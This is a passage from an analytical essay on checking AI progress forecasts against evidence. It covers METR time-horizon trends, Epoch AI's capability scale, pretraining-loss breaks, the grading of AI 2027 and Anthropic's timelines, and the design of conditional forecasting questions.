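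Estimates published less than a month after the date on the paper contradicted the single curve. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 came out on either side of the curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025, and a conversion formula from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives both a horizon of about 1.8 hours. The curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so it was about 3.6 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025 and was not among the 15 systems. It reports about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

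The evidence against the two-part model is not quite as clear. By June 2026 its base component was well past its inflection point and its reasoning component was halfway to its ceiling, so the model allowed roughly one more doubling. According to Cotra, the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, or about 11 hours in early July. One more doubling would bring that to around 20 hours, the model's ceiling. A 40-hour working week is only one doubling above the ceiling, and the estimates for the newest systems could easily be wrong by that much. The growth rate is stronger evidence, because METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months, whereas the model implied that it should be lengthening quickly by now.

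The explanation behind the two-part model also has problems, because it assumed that gains from base models had levelled off. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements showing that its base models have continued to improve since GPT-3.5, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Improvement was slow until early 2026 and has been much faster since.

The evidence refuted a particular ceiling and made a particular date very improbable. It does not bear on the general claim that growth must level off eventually, which nobody disputes and no measurement taken while growth continues could refute. The condition about breakthroughs would be testable only if "breakthrough" were defined. Ge and colleagues did not define it, so a defender could say that a breakthrough must have happened because growth continued. They could have defined it as, for example, a new training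 method that accounts for a stated share of the gains.

The paper's warning about exponential forecasts has held up better than its curves. The original line, which doubled every seven months, has also failed, because it rose too slowly. A forecast made from it in early 2025 for the horizon in late 2026 would have been too low by at least a factor of two.

The mathematics in the paper suggests that lengthening doubling times would be a better test than the date of a ceiling. Its theorem concerns the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, and then its growth rate falls each time a component technology levels off, until growth stops. With a fixed set of such technologies, the growth rate can only fall, so doubling times should lengthen well before the plateau. They have shortened since 2024. The two-part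 model allows growth to speed up while reasoning takes off, because it multiplies the base by 1 plus a term for reasoning. But it too requires a long stretch of lengthening doubling times before the plateau, and an observer can look for that without knowing the ceiling.

### How quickly a change of pace would show

Epoch AI has tested how soon researchers would notice a change in the other direction. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts AI systems and benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. It assumes that

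score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the system, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Because systems overlap on many benchmarks, a fit to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks can estimate all these numbers at once. On this scale, the best systems have improved by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

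The researchers then created artificial data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and fitted a line with one bend at an unknown date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. With moderate noise, and with all systems speeding up, detection took two to three months. With eight times as much noise, it took about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

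This is much quicker than the several-year delays that accumulating shocks produce. The simulated trends are straight lines with noise around them, so a lucky or unlucky system has no effect on later ones. Real shocks may accumulate, since a failed training run can set a company back for months.

The method is fast, but it often raises false alarms. When the researchers simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm could favour acceleration over steady progress by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6 to 1. An observer who thought an acceleration 10% likely beforehand should therefore raise that to at most about 23% after an alarm. The researchers recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further study,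 which is appropriate for evidence of this strength.

On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection. The shortfall is small, though, and time horizons give some independent support for the bend. Epoch AI's formula for converting its units into horizons turns the two slopes into doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's first published figure of seven and its latest of 3.6. The agreement on rates is encouraging, but it is only partly independent because the formula came from METR's earlier data.

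A newer case shows how much the answer depends on the measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published measurements for OpenAI of pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

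But indexes of finished systems' capabilities show no bend at that date. Researchers at METR suggest that systems also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that using it better can raise benchmark scores without much change in loss. Kaplan (2026) reports the same pattern at Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Large-scale reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a system learns from rewards, produced big capability gains with almost no change in loss.

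The break in the loss trend may also be a one-off. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the loss has dropped to a new level, and its rate of improvement should fall back towards the old one. If the loss is still falling at 0.156 a year at the end of 2027, catching up will be a poor explanation for the break.

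METR faced the same question of level and rate at Anthropic. It found that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay replotted the data and thought they fitted a single large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Both readings include a faster rate, but they differ on how much of the gain came from one step. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

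### Whether time horizons can carry the test

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined whether METR's measure could be right about the growth rate even if it is wrong about the levels. METR sets a task's length to the average time taken by the people who completed it, and treats that average as exact. The reanalysis accounted for people who failed, averages based on few attempts, and tasks whose length METR only estimated.

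The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected because multiplying every task length by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

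An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and the published data cannot rule this out. Those people would have finished faster than a typical expert, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are. In that case, the true horizon has been growing faster than the published one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports an error of this second kind in METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve (a spline) fitted to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The spline was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much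 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

By Epoch AI's conversion, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 about 46 minutes in December 2024, so the leading systems crossed the flat stretch between those dates. Some of the growth in that period required little improvement in underlying ability. If ability had improved steadily, the horizon should have grown more slowly once systems passed 30 minutes. It grew faster, so I see Fithian's result as a reason to distrust the early part of the trend line and to take the recent acceleration more seriously.

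In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to any claim that AI capability is growing exponentially or hitting a wall. Such claims need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and nobody has one. The same progress is exponential in METR's hours and a straight line in Epoch AI's units. Lewis is right that "exponential" describes the scale as much as the AI. The objection applies less to a sudden break, which produces a bend at the same date on every smooth scale, than to a gradual slowdown, which may be a straight line on another scale.

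The main practical problem is that METR has few very long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate. Cotra explained that the test was nearly saturated, so it could hardly distinguish one strong system from another. The tasks METR has added since then should help, but a single measurement is still weak evidence about the trend.

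### Benchmarks and real work

The investor and author Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the chart is misleading even if METR measures its own tasks correctly. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and 12 at OpenAI, or 16 after an adjustment that Faisal reports. Naam then estimated the horizons METR's test would give for the same companies' models by converting the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. His estimates were 41 times the real-work horizon for Google and 33 times for OpenAI. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, checkable ones.

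Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that Epoch AI's index may not be the right measure to convert. This is fair, since the conversion adds error, but that error would have to exceed a factor of 30 to explain the whole gap. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could matter when Naam compares their staff's experience with the best system anywhere, but not when he compares each company's models with the estimate for those same models.

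The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, and even a modest share of them can greatly shorten a measured 80% horizon. The system with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If 15% of the tasks that staff give it are impossible, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of under 4 minutes, so its measured 80% horizon falls by a factor of four. If 20% or more are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. On these assumptions, impossible tasks could account for a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

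Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, which matters more for testing the trend than a constant gap, since a constant gap changes only the level. He finds that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. A fixed share of impossible tasks does not explain that. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon should grow only 2.2-fold in four months, and noisy data can easily hide an increase of that size. Employees may also hand over harder work as the systems improve, just as Waymo's figures got worse when it moved its test cars to harder streets. Naam's data are the best evidence so far that progress on benchmarks carries over only slowly to real work, and another year of data would be much more informative than the first four months.

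### Readings that would count as a break

A test of METR's trend can use a forecast that starts at 40 hours in November 2026, since recent systems have reached a horizon of one working week, and doubles every 3.6 months. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about one doubling for a single reading. Two standard errors are then a factor of four, so a reading below a quarter of the forecast signals a slowdown and one above four times the forecast signals an acceleration. The reading should be the longest 50% horizon that METR has measured for any system by the date of the test, so that one company's disappointing release does not count as a break in the trend.

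| Date | Forecast | If the doubling time returns to 7 months | Slowdown if below | Acceleration if above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 130 hours | 70 hours | 32 hours | 510 hours |
| November 2027 | 400 hours | 130 hours | 100 hours | 1,600 hours |
| May 2028 | 1,300 hours | 240 hours | 320 hours | 5,100 hours |
| November 2028 | 4,100 hours | 430 hours | 1,000 hours | 16,000 hours |

In practice, the May 2027 reading can't reveal a slowdown, because its lower limit is below the level that systems have already reached. By November 2027, the test has a 91% chance of detecting that growth has stopped completely, but only a 35% chance of detecting a return to the seven-month doubling time. The chance of detecting that return rises to 67% in May 2028 and 89% in November 2028. Even if the trend continues unchanged, each reading has an almost 5% chance of crossing one of the limits, and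 the chance that at least one of four independent readings does so is about 17%, so it would be sensible to wait for a second reading before announcing a break.

If METR could halve the standard error, the limits would be a factor of two from the forecast, and the test would have an 89% chance of detecting the seven-month doubling time in November 2027, a year earlier than with the current error. Halving the error would mostly require more long tasks with measured human times. METR also needs to retest some of the same systems whenever it changes the tasks, because a new set could by itself produce a break in the measured trend.

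The time horizon will soon stop being a practical test, because the forecast for November 2028 is about two working years, and hardly anyone will time people on tasks that long. Epoch AI's scale will remain usable as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks. On the original version of that scale, the same slowdown would be a fall from 0.69 to 0.35 units a year, which was the pace before April 2024.

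The figures for real work need a separate limit because they test whether the benchmark trend carries over to the jobs people give to AI. OpenAI's 12 minutes would grow to two hours by the autumn of 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and to about 40 minutes if it doubled every seven. If OpenAI's staff still report less than 40 minutes by then while METR's readings are on the forecast line, the benchmark trend will have continued, but forecasters will have little reason to use it to predict when AI can do people's jobs.

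## AI forecasts checked before their dates

Several forecasters have already used METR's readings and similar measures to judge their predictions months before the dates they had named.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the length of tasks that AI systems would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She set the median above the old trend because growth might have sped up recently.

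Seven weeks later she wrote that the forecast was much too conservative. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the horizon had risen from about five hours to about 12, a pace of one doubling every two months.

The 12-hour reading for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence against her forecast. Her median implied a doubling about every 5.8 months, which would have put a system released in February at about 7 hours. That is inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If one reading has a standard error of one doubling, 12 hours is only 1.2 times as probable under the 3.6-month doubling time METR has since measured as under her forecast's pace.

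Cotra did not take the number literally either, and looked at the tasks behind it. METR estimated that 19 tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that systems would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks, and she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. Her January forecast had implied a less than 1% chance of that.

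METR's measured time horizon reached about 40 hours in November, and at the current pace it will be near 50 at the end of December. The forecaster's January median was therefore about one doubling too low, and her higher guess in March looks at least one doubling too high. However, the March guess was about the true horizon, and she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it.

### Fast progress that did not appear in 2025

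Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had seen reasonably strong arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025 because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. In August 2025 he wrote that such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. The projection in the same post implies that the actual horizon was a little over two hours.

He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, a likelihood ratio of 1.9 against. For the start of 2033, he went from 50% to 45%, a ratio of only 1.2. The difference makes sense, since a year without a leap matters more to a forecast for the next three years than to one for the next seven.

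Greenblatt then expected the horizon to double about every 170 days, which implied about 15 hours in November 2026. The real figure was more than twice that, and METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days. He was right about 2025, but the slower pace he inferred from it did not last. By spring 2026 he was forecasting earlier dates again, and a reader commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) thought they were earlier than his dates from the start of 2025.

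### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still thought things were "pretty well on track" that August, according to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*.

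In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable. He took powerful AI to mean systems that can automate AI research, the remote part of most other scientific research, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI systems are obviously incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027, he would call the prediction clearly falsified. He gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

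The outcome at the deadline would do little to settle whose forecast was better. Anthropic's wording left its confidence unclear, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%, against his own 6%. The likelihood ratio would then be 94/50, or 1.9, in his favour if powerful AI did not arrive, and about 8 in Anthropic's favour if it did. He therefore looked for earlier checks. Anthropic had published almost none, so he made his own by shortening the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length and working backwards from March 2027.

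His milestones concern engineering tasks inside an AI company. He guessed that the horizon on those tasks is half the horizon METR measures, so the last column doubles his task lengths.

| Date | Tasks that AI completes more often than not | Speed-up of research engineers | METR reading needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | one day | 1.8 times | 16 hours |
| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3 times | 160 hours |
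| September 2026 | many months | 5 times | over 1,000 hours |
| December 2026 | all research engineering | | |

In February, Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours was close to the March milestone, so no one could have rejected Anthropic's timeline then. By November, the horizon METR measured was 40 hours, still two doublings short of the June milestone and more than four short of September's. The gap on real work is probably wider. Under the timeline, AI would succeed the vast majority of the time in June on tasks of a day or two, but this autumn OpenAI's staff reported an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes.

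How much AI speeds up engineers is harder to score. Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 4 times in an April survey, ahead of the June milestone, but people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports an August estimate of 2 times by Kokotajlo and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. Both are close to the March milestone.

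The evidence most favourable to Anthropic is METR's finding that progress at the company has roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers 10 times faster might make AI progress only about 1.7 times as fast, and by that conversion Anthropic would already be past the September milestone. More likely, the conversion is wrong or AI helps with more than engineering, because 10-fold faster engineers are hard to reconcile with everyone's estimates of the speed-up.

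Greenblatt's extension of METR's trend gave 16 hours for the end of 2026, so AI has advanced faster than he expected but, on task length, much more slowly than Anthropic's date required. He had written that in such a case he would move his forecasts earlier and Anthropic should probably move its own later. Anthropic has instead told investors that it may soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Meeting that threshold would still leave Anthropic well short of powerful AI, so the prediction is very likely to fail in July.

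### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence, with dated numbers that others could check. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) scores the first year of the AI 2027 scenario by comparing actual progress on each number with predicted progress. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Averaged by category, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

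They then applied the slower pace to the rest of the scenario. In the original, which starts in April 2025, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, roughly months 21 to 33. At 65% of that pace, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, they moved the start of the takeoff to mid-2028 and its end to mid-2030.

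In August 2026 they raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping older predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had lowered the average. They also listed misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey question they had chosen to track public attention to AI showed no progress.

Their forecasts moved more than the grades did. Their dates got later during 2025, but in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's report then put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had given an acceleration that large by November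 a chance of less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI, if nobody deliberately slows development.

### Different curves through the same data

titotal's critique of the model behind *AI 2027* included the point that several different curves fit METR's readings and lead to very different futures. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors agree, and write that this part of the critique would have suited their own blog. They also conceded mistakes. One bug had made the model's median nine months too early. After all the corrections, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, the median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from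 about 55% to 30%.

They kept superexponential growth in their forecast and now think it deserved more than the 45% weight they first gave it. Since METR measures tasks by how long people take, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Reaching an infinite horizon with finite computing power requires growth faster than exponential. They also argue that very long tasks draw on much the same skills, so a system that can do one can soon do others.

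titotal objected that, with the model's median settings, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and asked what could change in five weeks to cause that. The authors' answer is that a human-relative horizon can jump in this way without the tasks becoming intrinsically harder. The argument from infinity is sound if such an AI ever exists, but it says only that the curve must bend upwards at some point. It gives no date.

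Later measurements have not settled the question. The horizon doubled about four times in the 15 months from August 2025 to November 2026. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.7 months fits that, but so does an accelerating curve whose first doubling takes 4.4 months and each later one 10% less than the one before. By November 2027, the exponential would reach about 400 hours and the accelerating curve about 1,400. The accelerating curve becomes infinite in the spring of 2029.

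Epoch AI compared curves by fitting each one to part of the data and measuring how well it predicted the rest. Three of its four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. The method is better than judging curves only by how well they bend to fit the data, but it can only test them over the period the data cover.

### Why slow forecasts failed first

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most, including his own, had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

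| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

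The largest miss was on when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median date in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He now reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

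Counting misses before the end of 2026 exaggerates how often the forecasts were too low. A best score can only rise, so Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 had already failed when the best score reached 40% at the end of 2025. A forecast that is too high cannot fail until the year is over, so Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue, which he suspects is too high, could not yet be counted as a miss in October. However, the timing does not explain misses as large as a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%.

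The misses are also not independent. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one, so one mistake about the rate made several of the predicted levels wrong.

Some forecasts were also too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a 2025 survey in which respondents expected the best system to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year. The best score was 81%. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So far, there is strong evidence against slow forecasts of capability and revenue, but almost none against slow forecasts of economic change.

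### Questions that would change minds

Some early results cannot settle a dispute because both sides expected them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thinks this did not come true on time and was a poor test. Anthropic's staff had reported working only 20–40% faster although AI probably wrote most of their code, so a high share of AI-written code is consistent with either a large or a small effect on research.

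The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees to find better questions. A tree starts from a question about a distant event. Forecasters propose events with nearer dates and estimate how probable the distant event would be if each nearer event happened and if it did not. The most informative nearer event becomes the first branching point, and the process repeats on each branch. An example of a conditional question, from *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), is how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash.

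Each forecaster's answers must satisfy

P(event) = P(yes) × P(event | yes) + P(no) × P(event | no)

so nobody can claim that both answers would make them more confident. It follows that a forecaster who says slow early progress is no evidence against a forecast must also admit that fast early progress is no evidence for it.

Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2029. The fast forecaster gives this a 60% chance and the slow one 10%. They answer three questions for the end of 2027, with these invented answers.

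| Will this happen by the end of 2027? | Fast: chance of yes | Fast: event after yes / no | Slow: chance of yes | Slow: event after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the code at leading AI companies | 95% | 61% / 41% | 80% | 11% / 6% |
| METR's horizon passes 400 hours | 50% | 80% / 40% | 30% | 17% / 7% |
| AI does a month-long research project unaided, as well as staff would | 60% | 80% / 30% | 10% | 55% / 5% |

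If the code question resolves yes, each forecaster's estimate moves by one percentage point. If the METR horizon question resolves yes, the gap between their estimates widens from 50 points to 63, because the forecaster who expects slower progress doubts that benchmark results carry over to research. The research project question is the best one because either answer cuts the gap to 25 points. It is also the question whose answer they disagree about most in advance.

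Conditional forecasts are hard to score. If a forecast gives an outcome an 80% chance provided a research project succeeds, and the project fails, nobody finds out whether 80% was right. AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and can answer thousands of them cheaply. Alexander, who talked to people at the institute, lists conditional forecasts first among the things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do.

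### Whether early hits support the final claim

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one path. If events keep following it, even at 75% of its pace, Kokotajlo sees that as a reason to expect the rest. Critics see two forecasts, one of fast but ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of an explosion after that, so they think getting the first right is little evidence for the second.

A small calculation shows how far the critics are right. Suppose an observer gives 50% to slow progress, 40% to fast progress without a takeoff and 10% to fast progress with one. Correct early predictions that are five times as probable under fast progress would raise the probability of a takeoff from 10% to 17%. More of them could never raise it above 20%, because they don't distinguish between the two kinds of fast progress. In February, the forecasters expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard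 to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

Forecasts that predict the same benchmark results can disagree about what causes them. A takeoff requires AI to speed up AI research, and that speed-up should be visible before superintelligence appears. METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up is the first detailed measurement at a leading company, which is why it changed the forecasters' minds more than any benchmark did. How strongly it supports a takeoff depends on how probable a speed-up of that size would have been without a takeoff, and nobody seems to have published that probability beforehand.

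Lifland and colleagues support their new dates with several extrapolations, which put the arrival of automated AI researchers between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, which makes the agreement between methods weaker evidence. One simple method assumes only that progress continues at its recent pace, while their full model also allows for AI speeding up research further.

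Whether AI's contribution is still growing can be tested within months. One version of the calculation puts the speed-up due to AI at 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November, so the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7. If that part grows by the same factor again, the speed-up will be about 3.5 times in May 2027. If November's figure came from a single jump, the speed-up will still be about 1.7 times. METR could repeat its assessment in May 2027. If its range of 1.3 to 3 is a 95% interval whose relative width stays the same, a result of 3.5 would favour continued growth over a single jump by about 300 to 1, and a result of 1.7 would favour a single jump by the same ratio.
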